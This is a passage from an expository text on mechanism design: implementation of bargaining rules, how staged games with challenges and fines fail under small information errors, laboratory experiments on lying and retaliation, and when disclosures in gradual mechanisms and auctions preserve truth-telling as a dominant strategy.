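Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, studies a rule that also makes two agents' utilities comparable, but adds them up. The *relative utilitarian* (RU) solution rescales each agent's utility so that disagreement is worth 0 and the agent's best outcome is worth 1, then selects every outcome with the highest total. Peitler proves that no extensive game form, with or without hidden moves, fully implements this rule for two agents if every bargaining problem can arise.

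The proof uses two people who must divide a dollar and care only about their average winnings. Every division of the whole dollar has a total of 1, so the rule prescribes them all, including those that give everything to one person. Full implementation then requires an equilibrium E₁ in which the first person gets the dollar and an equilibrium E₂ in which the second person gets it.

Suppose the first agent plays its strategy from E₁ and the second plays its strategy from E₂. No strategy gets the second agent anything against the first agent's, because E₁ is an equilibrium. The same holds for the first agent, because E₂ is an equilibrium. Both therefore receive 0, and neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Peitler extends this to a subgame-perfect equilibrium by specifying what follows a deviation. If the second agent deviates, play continues as in E₁, and if the first deviates, it continues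 as in E₂, so neither has a reason to deviate. In this equilibrium nobody gets any of the dollar, an outcome the rule never prescribes.

The argument does not apply to the multimatum, because a compromise never leaves either agent with the worst outcome. In the problems that Echenique and Núñez's theorem covers, both agents get the same share, which is at least one half, and each is indifferent among all the compromises. The RU solution causes trouble because it prescribes both extremes at once. Miyagawa and Hagiwara implemented it for two agents in earlier work, but they assumed bargaining problems in which only one outcome has the highest total.

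Peitler keeps the dollar problem and gives up the extremes instead. His game fully implements the RU outcomes that leave every agent better off than disagreement, provided that at least one always exists. The agents first make proposals simultaneously, without seeing each other's. Each proposal consists of an outcome and a number for each agent that measures how good the outcome is for that agent. If there are exactly two different proposals and their numbers have different totals, the agents vote openly on the one with the higher total. If an agent rejects it, that agent may choose any outcome with a probability equal to his or her number in the proposal, and otherwise they all get disagreement. Agents therefore reject proposals that overstate their benefits.

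These results cover particular rules. For one-shot games with two agents, economists have had necessary and sufficient conditions for implementation since about 1990, although the conditions can be hard to check. Echenique and Núñez note that the two-agent problem remains open for subgame-perfect implementation, since Vartiainen's full characterization applies only to three or more agents.

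## Test the staged game against doubt and against real players

Every staged game described so far assumes that the agents are certain of the state and that each expects the others to choose sensibly at every later move. In practice, a seller may misjudge the quality of her own goods, and an honest buyer may worry that she will falsely accuse him. Even small doubts of this kind can prevent a game of challenges and fines from producing the intended outcome.

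### When the seller stops trusting her own inspection

In the game with a good worth 14 or 10, a buyer who is challenged after announcing "low" pays a fine of 9. He can either buy the good for 6 or refuse and have a one-half chance of getting it free. If he expects the good to be worth v, buying gives him v − 6 and refusing gives him v/2 on average, so he buys only if v is above 12.

Aghion and colleagues keep these rules but let each party see only an occasionally wrong signal of the quality. The table gives counts for two of their error patterns, assuming 30,000 goods, half of them high quality, with their error parameter ε set at 0.02.

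| Buyer's signal, seller's signal | Buyer's signal more reliable: high quality | Buyer's signal more reliable: low quality | Low signals more reliable: high quality | Low signals more reliable: low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | 14,694 | 3 | 14,994 | 6 |
| High, low | 300 | 3 | 2 | 150 |
| Low, high | 3 | 300 | 2 | 150 |
| Low, low | 3 | 14,694 | 2 | 14,694 |

Both signals are right about 98 or 99 times in 100 under either pattern. What differs is the meaning of a disagreement.

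In the pattern where the buyer's signal is more reliable, suppose that he always announces what he saw, and that the seller sees a high signal but hears "low". She believes he is honest, so she infers that his signal was low. This combination of signals occurs with 303 goods, of which 300 are of low quality, so she concludes that her own signal was wrong. If she challenged him, he would refuse to buy, because even if he worked out that her signal was high, he would expect the good to be worth only about 10.04. She would pay a fine of 9 and lose a sale at 10, so she does not challenge him.

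But a buyer with a high signal can then also say "low". The seller will not challenge him, so the buyer pays 10 for a good he expects to be worth almost 14. Honesty therefore cannot be an equilibrium, because the buyer profits from lying when the seller trusts him.

Aghion and colleagues show that the buyer's lies cannot die out as the signal errors do. If he were almost always honest and the seller almost always challenged a "low" that contradicted her signal, a buyer with a high signal would expect about −1 from lying and 0 from honesty, so he would never lie. But then the seller would trust his word over her own signal and stop challenging.

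The other pattern allows a worse equilibrium, in which the buyer says "low" whatever his signal, the seller never challenges him, and every good sells for 10 regardless of quality. She learns nothing from his announcement, so after a high signal she still believes the quality is high. She doesn't challenge him because he would then refuse to buy. Even a buyer with a high signal might attribute an unexpected challenge to a mistake, which sellers make far more often after a low signal. Of the 152 goods with a high signal for him and a low one for her, 150 are of low quality, so he would value the good at about 10.05 and refuse it.

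This is a *sequential equilibrium*. Each agent makes the best choice at every information set given their beliefs there, and Bayes' rule could produce those beliefs if everybody made tiny mistakes. The definition lets the buyer suppose that some mistakes are more likely than others. This freedom does not help him when he knows the quality for certain, because no challenge could change his mind about the good. But if he is slightly uncertain about the quality, his otherwise empty threat to refuse becomes credible again.

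### Why monotonicity comes back

Aghion and colleagues prove that any staged game has this weakness if it implements a rule that is not Maskin monotonic. Suppose the rule prescribes a in θ but not in θ′, although a falls in nobody's ranking when the state changes from θ to θ′. The strategies that lead to a in θ are still a Nash equilibrium in θ′. Subgame perfection excludes them because they rely on a threat that one agent would not carry out in that state. Aghion and colleagues choose the signals so that this agent, when the time comes to act, doubts the state enough to carry out the threat.

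The pricing rule in the example is not monotonic. When the quality turns out to be high, getting the good for 10 does not fall in the buyer's ranking, and the seller's preferences stay the same. Monotonicity would therefore require the price to stay at 10.

The theorem has a definite scope:

- **Games.** There are finitely many states, stages and messages, and everyone sees what happened in earlier stages. Agents may move at the same time within a stage. An extension covers many games with countably many messages, such as contests to name the highest number.
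- **Perturbations.** Only the joint probabilities of states and signals change. The value of each outcome in each state stays fixed, and nobody cares about messages for their own sake. Earlier work by Drew Fudenberg, David Kreps and David Levine had allowed broader changes, such as a small chance that a player simply enjoys telling the truth.
- **Equilibria.** For some sequence of perturbations that approaches complete information, the game has sequential equilibria whose outcomes approach one that the rule does not prescribe. The theorem does not say that every small error has this effect, or that the good equilibria disappear.

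The perturbations are small in that everyone is nearly certain of the state, nearly certain that everyone else is nearly certain of it, and so on.

Aghion and colleagues also show that honest equilibria can disappear in Moore and Repullo's two-agent games with fines. If the rule is not strategy-proof, some arbitrarily small perturbation leaves no pure-strategy equilibrium in which each agent honestly announces his or her own preferences. If the challenger must also report her own signal honestly, even approximate honesty fails for every rule, with or without randomisation. But a challenger who trusts the announcement will repeat it even when her own signal differs, which counts as dishonest but need not lead to a wrong outcome.

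When payoffs are linear in money, a one-shot game can implement any monotonic function in a way that survives small errors. Its good equilibrium is strict, meaning that anyone who deviates does worse, and small errors do not create new equilibria far from the old ones. A designer therefore most needs stages for non-monotonic functions, where they are fragile. Kim-Sau Chung and Jeffrey Ely reached a similar conclusion in 2003 about one-shot games in which nobody plays a weakly dominated strategy, so Palfrey and Srivastava's alternative to stages does not avoid the problem.

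Aghion and colleagues apply their analysis to the theory of the firm with an example in which a seller can make an unobserved investment that raises the chance her good will be valuable. Only the buyer later learns its value. If whoever holds the good after a failed trade can still use it elsewhere, a contract can induce nearly efficient investment. They argue that no contract does as well without this outside option, which they interpret as ownership of an asset.

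The theorem is a worst-case result because the analyst can choose both the pattern of errors and the beliefs that support the bad equilibrium. Experiments are needed to test whether real buyers and sellers would behave this way.

### Buyers who lie although nobody is in doubt

The first experiments suggested that players have limited foresight. Martin Sefton and Abdullah Yavas (1996) tested staged versions of Abreu and Matsushima's game of repeated reports, in which more stages should strengthen the incentive to be honest. The 4-stage version performed better than the 8- and 12-stage versions, even though only the longer versions gave players the right incentives. Elena Katok, Sefton and Yavas (2002) compared simultaneous and sequential versions and concluded that people eliminate dominated strategies for only a few rounds and look only a few steps ahead.

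With these findings in mind, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, tested a game that requires only two steps of backward induction. A good is worth 70 or 20 to the buyer, who announces one of these values and pays half of it unless the seller challenges him. She may challenge either announcement. If she does, he pays a fine of 25 and can then buy the good at 75 if he announced 70, or at 25 if he announced 20. If he buys, the seller receives the price and his fine. If he refuses, she also pays 25 and nobody gets the good.

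When the good is worth 70, the buyer's payoffs are:

| Buyer announces | No challenge | Challenge, he buys | Challenge, he refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 35 | −30 | −25 |
| 20 | 60 | 20 | −25 |

The main experiment involved 348 students at the University of Melbourne in 16 sessions. Each student remained a buyer or a seller for all 20 rounds and met the same partner at most once in each half. In each round, the buyer and seller each privately saw a ball from the container being traded. In the ten rounds without noise, valuable containers held only red balls and the others held only blue ones, so both parties knew the value. In the other ten rounds, 5 or 10 per cent of the balls were the wrong colour. Half of the sessions began with the noisy rounds.

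Without noise, the later stages went almost as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged 93.4 per cent of lies and fewer than 5 per cent of honest announcements. More than 90 per cent of the liars they challenged bought the good, while the honest buyers they challenged almost never did. But when the good was worth 70, buyers announced 20 in 30.8 per cent of cases, and the rate was still about a quarter in the last four rounds.

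Many buyers lied even though lying was a mistake, given what sellers actually did. An honest buyer faced a 4.1 per cent chance of a challenge and could expect to earn about 32.5, while a liar who bought when challenged could expect about 22.6.

To find the answer, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues studied buyers' beliefs. They ran a further experiment with 90 participants over 30 or 40 rounds and gave buyers a financial incentive to state their beliefs truthfully. The expected payoffs below are based on the average beliefs and the actual challenge rates.

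| | Buyers' average belief | What sellers did |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a challenge after an honest "70" | 30.4% | 9.1% |
| Chance of a challenge after a false "20" | 58.7% | 85.0% |
| Expected payoff from honesty | 16.8 | 29.5 |
| Expected payoff from lying | 36.5 | 26.0 |

Buyers feared that sellers would punish honesty and hoped that they would overlook lies. Even when buyers told the truth, their beliefs implied a higher payoff from lying in 72.7 per cent of cases. Much of the honesty therefore seems to have come from a dislike of lying rather than from the mechanism's incentives. Experience did little to correct these beliefs, because a buyer who always lies never finds out how sellers treat an honest "70". About a quarter of the buyers lied in all of the last ten rounds and in at least 90 per cent of rounds overall, and they accounted for nearly two thirds of all lies.

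To test whether fear was causing the lies, the experimenters ran sessions with 82 more participants in which sellers could not challenge an announcement of 70. When the noise-free rounds came second, the share of lies fell to 7.1 per cent. This drop is good evidence that the lies did not come from a general inability to reason backwards, since these buyers still had to foresee a challenge to a false "20" and their own response to it. It also suggests a simple fix: removing any challenge the game can do without. This works only when a single agent has preferences to reveal or the agents' preferences are perfectly correlated, because in other cases the designer needs the extra challenges.

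Maskin suggested to Aghion, Fehr and colleagues that people who write their own contract will talk beforehand about how to play it, and so may have less to fear from one another's mistakes. The experimenters accept the point and suggest testing it. Strangers assigned to a game in a laboratory could not talk beforehand, so they may fear mistakes more than long-standing business partners do.

### What noise adds

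With noise, honest play in this game breaks down for a different reason. Both parties' signals are now equally reliable, so a challenge can make the buyer doubt his own. Suppose he sees a blue ball, honestly announces 20 and is then challenged. If he believes sellers challenge only when they have seen red, the two signals cancel out, so he values the good at 45 and buys at 25. A seller who has also seen blue can exploit this, because she earns 50 from a false challenge and 10 from staying silent.

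Aghion, Fehr and colleagues found some of this behaviour. The last two rows concern buyers and sellers who saw a blue ball, after an announcement of 20:

| | No noise | 5% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers with a high signal who announced 20 | 30.8% | 45.9% | 52.2% |
| Such announcements challenged by sellers with a high signal | 93.4% | 85.2% | 88.6% |
| False challenges by sellers | 4.8% | 20.7% | 18.8% |
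| Buyers who bought after a challenge | 2.4% | 27.7% | 30.2% |

Sellers still challenged most lies, so lying remained a poor bet. But only 25.4 per cent of buyers now thought that a seller would always challenge a lie, compared with 42.4 per cent without noise. Buyers were also more afraid that sellers would challenge honest announcements. The sessions that ruled out challenges to "70" help to separate these two effects. In the second half of those sessions, 27.0 per cent of buyers with a high signal lied when there was 10 per cent noise, compared with 7.1 per cent without noise. Fear of a false challenge cannot explain this gap, so doubt about the value evidently matters too.

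Noise of 1 per cent may be enough to increase lying. In four more sessions with 82 participants, signals were wrong 1 per cent of the time, and the share of lies did not differ significantly from the share with 5 per cent noise. But the noisy rounds always came first in these sessions, so practice probably explains part of the apparent effect. In the main experiment, noise appeared to raise lying by 26 percentage points when it came first and by only 11 when it came second.

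### Buyers who hit back

A challenge can also fail because it makes the buyer angry. In *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) showed that large fines provoke retaliation against people who use arbitration legitimately. Sellers then become reluctant to challenge, so lying becomes profitable. Given the choice, participants opted out of such a mechanism in most cases.

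The game with values 14 and 10 is especially vulnerable to this. Refusing to buy after a challenge costs a lying buyer only 1 but reduces the seller's payoff from 15 to −9, so he can destroy a dollar of hers for about 4 cents of his own. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues cite estimates from a related mechanism that people will pay between 17 and 46 cents to destroy a dollar of the other player's payoff after a legitimate challenge. A buyer willing to pay that much would refuse, and the seller would foresee this and not challenge him, so his lie would succeed.

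Larger fines make the problem worse. The buyer has already paid his own fine when he decides, so a larger one doesn't raise the cost of refusing, but the seller has more to lose. Cutting the test price of 6 would help only a little, because below 5 even the buyer of a low-quality good would accept. The Melbourne game was much safer because a liar had to give up 45 to take 75 from the seller, or 60 cents per dollar, and few did so. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues chose these payments to keep retaliation out of the noise-free rounds. With noise, retaliation is harder to rule out, because a buyer who is unsure of the value may be almost indifferent about buying, and even mild resentment can then make him refuse.

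Fehr and colleagues responded by adding retaliation to the theory. In their model, each player maximises their own payoff minus a fraction of the other player's. That fraction depends on the player's character and on how the other has behaved. They used the model to design a more robust mechanism, which achieved high rates of truth-telling and efficiency in the laboratory.

### Ask both sides at once

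*Getting dynamic implementation to work* (Chen, Holden and colleagues, 2023) offers a more general reply. Its Simultaneous Report mechanisms have two stages and can fully implement any social choice function when agents have complete information. They rely on *initial rationalizability*, which assumes that agents start out expecting one another to be rational, to expect rationality from others, and so on, but assumes nothing about what agents believe after an unexpected move.

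A small example shows why simultaneous reports help. The rules and fines are invented, but the good is again worth 14 or 10. The buyer and seller report the quality at the same time. If they agree, the buyer pays the value they reported. If they disagree, the buyer pays a fine of 20 and takes the earlier test, in which buying for 6 indicates high quality and refusing indicates low quality. If the buyer's choice supports the seller's report, the seller receives the buyer's fine. Otherwise the seller also pays 20, and both fines go to a third party.

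| Quality | Buyer reports | Seller's payoff from "high" | Seller's payoff from "low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 14 | 6 − 20 = −14 |
| High | Low | 6 + 20 = 26 | 10 |
| Low | High | 14 | 20 |
| Low | Low | −20 | 10 |

As long as the seller expects the buyer to choose sensibly in the test, she does best to report honestly, whatever the buyer reports. The buyer can foresee this, so he is honest too, because lying about a high-quality good would leave him with 14 − 6 − 20 = −12 instead of 0.

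Now suppose the buyer knows the value but the seller's signal is wrong 2 per cent of the time. The seller still does best to report her signal, whatever the buyer's strategy. She reports before hearing his report, so she cannot use it to decide whether to ignore her signal.

The example is less secure if the buyer also has doubts. When low signals are more reliable than high ones, there is again an equilibrium in which the buyer and seller always report "low". If the seller unexpectedly reported "high", a buyer with a high signal could think that a seller with a low signal had made a mistake, decide that the quality was probably low, and refuse to buy. The seller would then have to pay 20.

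Chen and colleagues prove that their mechanisms are robust to small amounts of incomplete information about the state. But when the rule is not monotonic, the 2012 theorem still applies to their staged games, so some perturbations leave a bad sequential equilibrium. A designer therefore has to consider what the agents might be unsure about. The example suggests that doubts about one another's preferences are much safer than doubts about their own.

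In the laboratory, one of these mechanisms induced truth-telling with both complete and incomplete information. It produced more truth-telling and greater efficiency than several earlier mechanisms, and participants were willing to use it when they had a choice. It also led to efficient investment when both parties had to invest before trading, the case in which efficiency should be hardest to achieve according to the theory of incomplete contracts.

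Other recent designs simplify the moves without addressing doubt about the state. In *Price & Choose* (2022), one agent sets a price for every outcome and the other picks an outcome and pays its price. *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu* (2025) applies this idea to insurance-like agreements. Its main advantage over Moore and Repullo's general game is that when a rule allows several outcomes, the agents don't have to simultaneously announce the same one. *Price & Choose* leaves incomplete information with interdependent preferences as a possible extension.

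### Games in which moves are signals

A designer can assume from the start that agents have private preferences and use their moves as information, rather than only protecting the game against small doubts. In *Extensive Form Implementation in Incomplete Information Environments*, Bergin and Sen build on the fact that what an announcement reveals depends on whether people are honest. "I prefer a" reveals the speaker's preference if everyone tells the truth, but reveals nothing if everyone says it regardless of what they prefer.

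Bergin and Sen's simplest example is a majority vote. Three voters each prefer a or b, independently of one another, and the rule selects whichever most of them prefer. A one-shot vote has a bad equilibrium in which everyone always votes for a, since no single voter can change the result. Bergin and Sen let the first voter add a challenge to her vote. If she challenges and the vote is unanimous, the second voter chooses the outcome. Otherwise the majority decides.

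When everyone is honest, a challenge changes nothing, because a second voter who voted for a also chooses a. If everyone instead votes for a regardless of preference, a first voter who prefers b can vote for a and add a challenge. She gains by doing so because the second voter may also prefer b, in which case he will choose it, so the bad equilibrium breaks down. It is also not an equilibrium for her to challenge while everyone votes for a, because a third voter who prefers a would vote for b to prevent unanimity and keep the decision with the majority.

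The second voter's preferences stay the same in this example, and honesty affects only what his vote reveals about them. In another of Bergin and Sen's examples, the information changes what an agent wants to do. One agent announces whether the state is a or b, another may challenge the announcement, and a third then chooses between outcomes d and e. The third agent prefers d in state a, and e in state b or when he has no information. If the announcer is honest, a challenge to "a" leads to d, which the challenger dislikes. If the announcer says "a" in both states, the third agent learns nothing from the announcement and chooses e, which the challenger prefers to a. If the announcer always names the wrong state, the third agent takes "a" to mean b and again chooses e, which the challenger prefers to a in that state. She therefore has a reason to challenge only if the announcer is dishonest.

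*Posterior reversal* is Bergin and Sen's general condition for games of this kind. For every pattern of lies, some message must lead agents to hold different beliefs than they would if everyone were honest, and this difference must reverse some agent's ranking of two outcomes. The designer must also be able to reward whoever exposes the lies and punish a false alarm. Moore and Repullo used preference reversals for the same purpose, but there the state itself had to change an agent's ranking.

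When agents have incomplete information, staged games can achieve things that the most powerful one-shot games cannot. Bergin and Sen describe two agents whose payoffs depend on both their own type and the other's. Averaged over the other agent's possible types, each agent's own two types have identical preferences. The two types therefore have no reason to behave differently before anyone has moved, and Abreu and Matsushima's one-shot methods cannot distinguish them. If the agents announce their types honestly in a first round, each learns the other's type, and the two types of each agent then have different preferences. With complete information, one-shot games without weakly dominated strategies usually do better than staged games.

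Baliga (1999), in *Implementation in Economic Environments with Incomplete Information*, shows that the conditions become much simpler with money. He assumes unlimited transfers and at least three agents, whose types are independent and whose preferences each depend only on their own type. A staged game can then implement a social choice function in sequential equilibrium if two conditions hold. First, for any two different profiles of preferences, some agent must rank a pair of outcomes one way under one profile and the opposite way under the other. Second, the function must be *incentive compatible*, meaning that an agent who expects the others to be honest does at least as well on average by being honest too.

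In Baliga's game, everyone announces their preferences and then says whether they accept the announced profile. A lone objector can start a test by naming a different profile, and an agent with a suitable preference reversal then shows which profile is right. A false objection brings a heavy fine. Money provides the rewards and punishments that posterior reversal requires, but the game still relies on contests to name the highest number and on fines with no upper limit.

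No arrangement of stages can remove the need for incentive compatibility. If only the buyer knows whether the good is worth 14 or 10, no game can make him pay its full value in both cases, because when it is worth 14 he could play as if it were worth 10 and keep the difference of 4.

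## Decide what agents may learn before they report private preferences

If only the buyer knows what a good is worth to him, nobody else can challenge his claims about it. Designers who face private preferences therefore often look for a strategy-proof rule, for which the direct mechanism is enough. Collecting the reports in stages can still have advantages. Wang and Zheng (2025), in *On the Dominance of Truth-telling in Gradual Mechanisms*, cite research on staged games that are easier to play, protect the players' privacy or make the designer's conduct easier to trust. But an agent who learns about the others' reports can react to them, which can leave someone else without a dominant strategy, as happened when the three club members voted aloud.

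Wang and Zheng's example is *serial dictatorship*, a rule under which the first agent gets her favourite item, the second gets his favourite among those left, and so on. Suppose there are three agents and three items, a, b and c. The designer can let agent 1 pick an item, then show agent 2 the remaining two and let him pick. Agent 3 gets the last item. Agents 1 and 2 each get whatever they pick, so picking their favourite available item is a dominant strategy.

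Now suppose agent 2 reports his whole ranking first, and agent 1 learns whether he put a at the top before she picks. She still has first choice, but she could now plan to take a if he ranks it first and b otherwise. If his true ranking is a, b, c, an honest report leaves him with b. If he reports b, a, c instead, she takes b and he gets a, so honesty is no longer a dominant strategy for him.

Agent 1 has little reason to adopt this plan, because it doesn't depend on her preferences. If she picks her favourite instead, agent 2 loses nothing by reporting honestly. But a dominant strategy is appealing because he can follow it without considering her plan, and in this version he has to consider it.

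### Forms and messages

*Information Design of Dynamic Mechanisms* (Chew and Wang, 2022) describes a *gradual mechanism* as an exchange between the agents and an administrator. The administrator sends an agent a form that lists several categories of preferences, and the agent ticks one. The next form divides that category into smaller ones. Each form comes with a private message that may contain some information about what the other agents have ticked. The administrator continues until the answers determine the outcome.

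An agent's *types* are her possible preferences. Every move in a gradual mechanism is a set of the mover's types. The sets on a form do not overlap, and together they make up the set she chose last time, or all her types if she has not moved yet. At the end, the outcome is the one that the social choice function f prescribes for every combination of types consistent with the agents' choices. The direct mechanism is the special case in which everyone receives one form at the start, and each set on it contains a single type.

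An honest agent always chooses the one available set that contains her true type, and no agent can contradict an earlier answer. These restrictions limit the designer little, since Wang and Zheng note that any game that implements a function in dominant strategies can be turned into a gradual mechanism that implements the same function. This involves removing the branches that nobody reaches in equilibrium, then relabeling each remaining move with the set of types that would make it.

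If f is strategy-proof, an agent can gain from a lie only if it changes what another agent learns and, in turn, how that agent answers. Suppose each of the other agents answers throughout according to one fixed type, whether or not it is their true type. The outcome is then the one the direct mechanism would produce for those types, so the agent does best by answering truthfully.

### Which changes can harm incentives

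Wang and Zheng break the difference between a gradual mechanism and the direct mechanism into small steps of three kinds:

- *Splitting* asks an agent who would otherwise have finished to make her last answer more precise. Nobody else sees the extra answer.
- *Coalescing* merges two consecutive moves by the same agent into one, provided that she learns nothing between them.
- *Illuminating* divides one of an agent's information sets in two, so that she can distinguish histories that she could not distinguish before.

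They illustrate these steps with two voters and three candidates, L, M and R. A type L voter ranks them L, M, R, and a type R voter ranks them R, M, L. A type M voter likes M best and is indifferent between the other two. The rule is strategy-proof and elects L if both voters are type L, R if both are type R, and M otherwise.

Suppose voter 1 first says whether M is her favourite. If it is, voter 2 only has to say whether M is his favourite too. If it isn't, voter 2 reports his exact type, and voter 1 then chooses between L and R without seeing his report. Four steps lead from here to the direct mechanism:

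1. Split voter 2's vague answer "L or R" into L and R, and coalesce the extra question with the one before it. He now always reports his exact type.
2. Voter 1 learns nothing between her two moves, so coalesce them. She now reports her exact type at the start.
3. Voter 2 still learns whether voter 1 reported M. Reverse this illumination by merging his two information sets.
4. Voter 2 now learns nothing before he reports, so coalescing moves his report to the start as well.

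Splitting and coalescing can't affect agents' incentives, because they leave every agent with the same information about the others when it matters. Chew and Wang use a different argument to reach a similar conclusion. They show that two gradual mechanisms offer essentially the same strategies and outcomes if and only if each agent receives the same flow of information in both.

Illuminating is different because it can stop honesty from being best for the agents who don't receive the information. Honesty is still best for the agent who does, because with the others' plans fixed, she can bring about the same outcomes as before. But she can also make plans that were previously impossible, and honesty must now be best for everyone else against those plans too.

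In the voting example, the illumination is harmless. M wins as soon as voter 1 reports M, so she doesn't care how voter 2 reacts to that report. The designer could also show voter 1's exact type to voter 2. If voter 1 is type L and reports L, either L or M wins. If she reports anything else, either M or R wins. Honesty therefore never gives her a worse result than lying, however voter 2 reacts.

### How to test a disclosure

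Suppose an illumination lets agent i distinguish situation A from situation B. Take another agent, j, and fix plans for everyone else under which A arises if j reports type θⱼ and B arises if j reports θⱼ′. Agent i might then report any types θᵢ in A and θᵢ′ in B that her earlier answers allow. Under their plans, the remaining agents report θᵣ in A and θᵣ′ in B.

The illumination is *incentive-preserving* if, in every such case, agent j with true type θⱼ likes f(θᵢ, θⱼ, θᵣ) at least as much as f(θᵢ′, θⱼ′, θᵣ′), and with true type θⱼ′ likes the second outcome at least as much as the first. So agent j must not want to lie even if agent i responds to the lie in the way that is best for j and to the truth in the way that is worst for j.

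The bad version of serial dictatorship fails this test. Let θⱼ be agent 2's true ranking a, b, c, and let θⱼ′ be b, a, c. Agent 1 can report that she wants a when agent 2 reports θⱼ and b when he reports θⱼ′. The rule then gives agent 2 item b if he is honest and item a if he lies.

Wang and Zheng's first theorem applies to a gradual mechanism for a strategy-proof function and a chain of illuminations that leads from that mechanism to the direct mechanism. Honesty is a dominant strategy in the gradual mechanism if and only if every illumination in the chain is incentive-preserving.

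Wang and Zheng first prove that such a chain always exists. They split answers until every course of play reveals everyone's exact type, then coalesce moves and reverse illuminations. Each coalescing or reversal reduces the number of information sets, so the process must end, and it can end only when each agent has a single information set, as in the direct mechanism. They then follow the chain backwards from the direct mechanism, where honesty is dominant because f is strategy-proof. Splitting and coalescing keep it dominant, and an illumination does so exactly when it passes the test.

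A designer can use this theorem to build a mechanism by starting with sealed reports and adding one disclosure at a time. The second theorem, which does not require a chain, is easier to use for checking a finished mechanism. Its condition concerns the points where one agent can react to another. At such a point, agent i might reach either of two information sets next after making the same move, and j's report determines which one, given fixed plans for everyone except i and j. The mechanism is *reaction-proof* if, at every such point and given those plans, an honest agent j likes any outcome that may follow at least as much as any that might have followed a lie leading to the other set. According to the theorem, honesty is dominant in a gradual mechanism for a strategy-proof function if and only if the mechanism is reaction-proof.

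One direction is immediate, because if a harmful reaction exists, agent i can plan to react that way. For the other, suppose agent j gains from a lie against some set of plans. Since f is strategy-proof, the lie can help only if it changes another agent's report. At some point, that agent must have reached different information sets after the same earlier moves, depending on whether j lied, and reaction-proofness fails there.

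Wang and Zheng apply the second theorem to four voters and five candidates, A to E. Some voters rank the candidates from A to E and the others from E to A. The winner depends on how many voters report the first ranking:

| Voters reporting A to E | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | A | B | C | D | E |

The voters report in turn. Voter 3 sees voter 1's report, but nobody else learns anything. Suppose voter 1 prefers A. If voters 2 and 4 both report that they prefer A to E, an honest report from voter 1 leads to A or B, depending on voter 3, and a lie leads to B or C. The same holds for any other reports by voters 2 and 4. Voter 3 can at most cancel the effect of voter 1's report, so voter 1 never gains by lying.

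If voter 4 could see her report as well, the mechanism would fail, so a disclosure that is harmless by itself can do harm when combined with another. Voters 3 and 4 could both plan to report the opposite of whatever she reports. Her honest report would then elect C, and a lie would elect B, if voter 2 reported A to E.

Checking every set of plans is laborious, so the third theorem gives a simpler condition that is sufficient but not necessary. A mechanism is *strongly reaction-proof* if, whenever agent i can react to agent j, j is indifferent among all the outcomes still possible after at least one of the two histories that i can distinguish. This usually means that j's own outcome is already certain. The two-voter mechanism meets this condition, but the four-voter one doesn't.

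To prove that the condition is sufficient, Wang and Zheng trace the honest and dishonest courses of play back to the earliest points from which j is indifferent about the rest. Some set of reports by the others is consistent with both points. Because f is strategy-proof, honesty is at least as good for j as lying when those reports are held fixed. Since j is indifferent about what follows either point, the same comparison holds for the actual outcomes. *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness* (2020) considers an extreme case where one of two agents gets the same utility from every outcome. The designer can then tell the other agent everything.

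### What bidders may see in an auction

A sealed-bid *second-price auction* gives the item to the highest bidder at a price equal to the second-highest bid. Bidding her true value is a dominant strategy for each bidder because her bid affects whether she wins but not the price she pays if she wins. Bidding more than her value can only add wins at prices of at least her value, and bidding less can only forfeit wins at prices of at most her value.

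Sealing the bids matters because a bidder who sees another's bid can make his own depend on it. Suppose bidder 1 values the item at 100 and bidder 2 sees her bid before making his own. He could plan to bid 101 if she bids exactly 100, and zero otherwise. Her honest bid of 100 would then lose, but a bid of 99 would win her the item for nothing.

An *ascending auction* can implement the same rule in stages. In Wang and Zheng's version, each bidder's value is a whole number from 1 to m. The price starts at 1, and at each price p below m the remaining bidders either stay or leave:

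- If at least two stay, the price rises by 1.
- If one stays, that bidder wins and pays p.
- If nobody stays, one of those who have just left wins at random and pays p.

If the price reaches m, one of the remaining bidders is chosen at random to win and pays m. A bidder who stays at price p reports a value above p, and one who leaves reports a value of exactly p, so this is a gradual mechanism. The designer still has to choose how much the bidders see.

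With two bidders and two price levels, no gradual mechanism can keep honesty dominant if either bidder learns about the other's value before finishing their own report. Suppose bidder 1 values the item at 2, and bidder 2 sees her move at price 1 and copies it. If she stays, as honesty requires, he stays too, and one of them wins at random and pays 2. Her payoff is zero whether she wins or loses. If she leaves, he leaves too, and she has a one-half chance of getting the item for 1, so her expected payoff is ½ × (2 − 1) = 0.5. Wang and Zheng give a general condition for identifying rules under which any such learning prevents honesty from being dominant.

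Finer price steps do not solve the problem. Suppose bidder 1 values the item at 10 and bidder 2 copies her at every price. She gains nothing by honestly staying until the price reaches 10, but gains 4.5 on average by leaving at price 1. If bidder 2 values the item at more than 1 and cares only about this sale, he would not copy her exit, because he could stay and win outright at price 1. As with serial dictatorship, dominance fails because of a plan the other agent has no good reason to adopt.

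Some designers may therefore prefer a weaker standard. Nagel and Saitto propose *as-if dominance*, which Wang and Zheng describe as requiring a strategy to be a best response only to "naive" deviations by others. Nagel and Saitto use it to explain why online platforms such as eBay chose their auction formats. A weaker standard may also reduce communication. For some functions, a staged game with dominant strategies may need exponentially more communication than one in which honesty is merely a Nash equilibrium for every combination of types.

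With three bidders and two price levels, the designer can disclose something without harming anyone's incentives. Bidders 1 and 2 decide at the same time, and bidder 3 then learns only whether both of them stayed. Bidder 1's move affects this message only if bidder 2 stays, so the following table assumes that he does. Each row pairs honesty with a lie and lets bidder 3 respond differently to each:

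| Bidder 1's value | Honest move and bidder 3's response | Payoff | Lie and bidder 3's response | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | She stays, he leaves | 0 | She leaves, he stays | 0 |
| 2 | She stays, he stays | 0 | She leaves, he leaves | 0 |
| 1 | She leaves, he stays | 0 | She stays, he leaves | −1/2 |
| 1 | She leaves, he leaves | 0 | She stays, he stays | −1/3 |

Honesty is at least as good as lying in all four rows. Since bidder 2 stays, bidder 1 loses the auction if she leaves, and the price rises to 2 if she stays. Bidder 3's response can change only bidder 1's chance of winning at 2, which gains her nothing even if her value is 2. The same reasoning applies to bidder 2.

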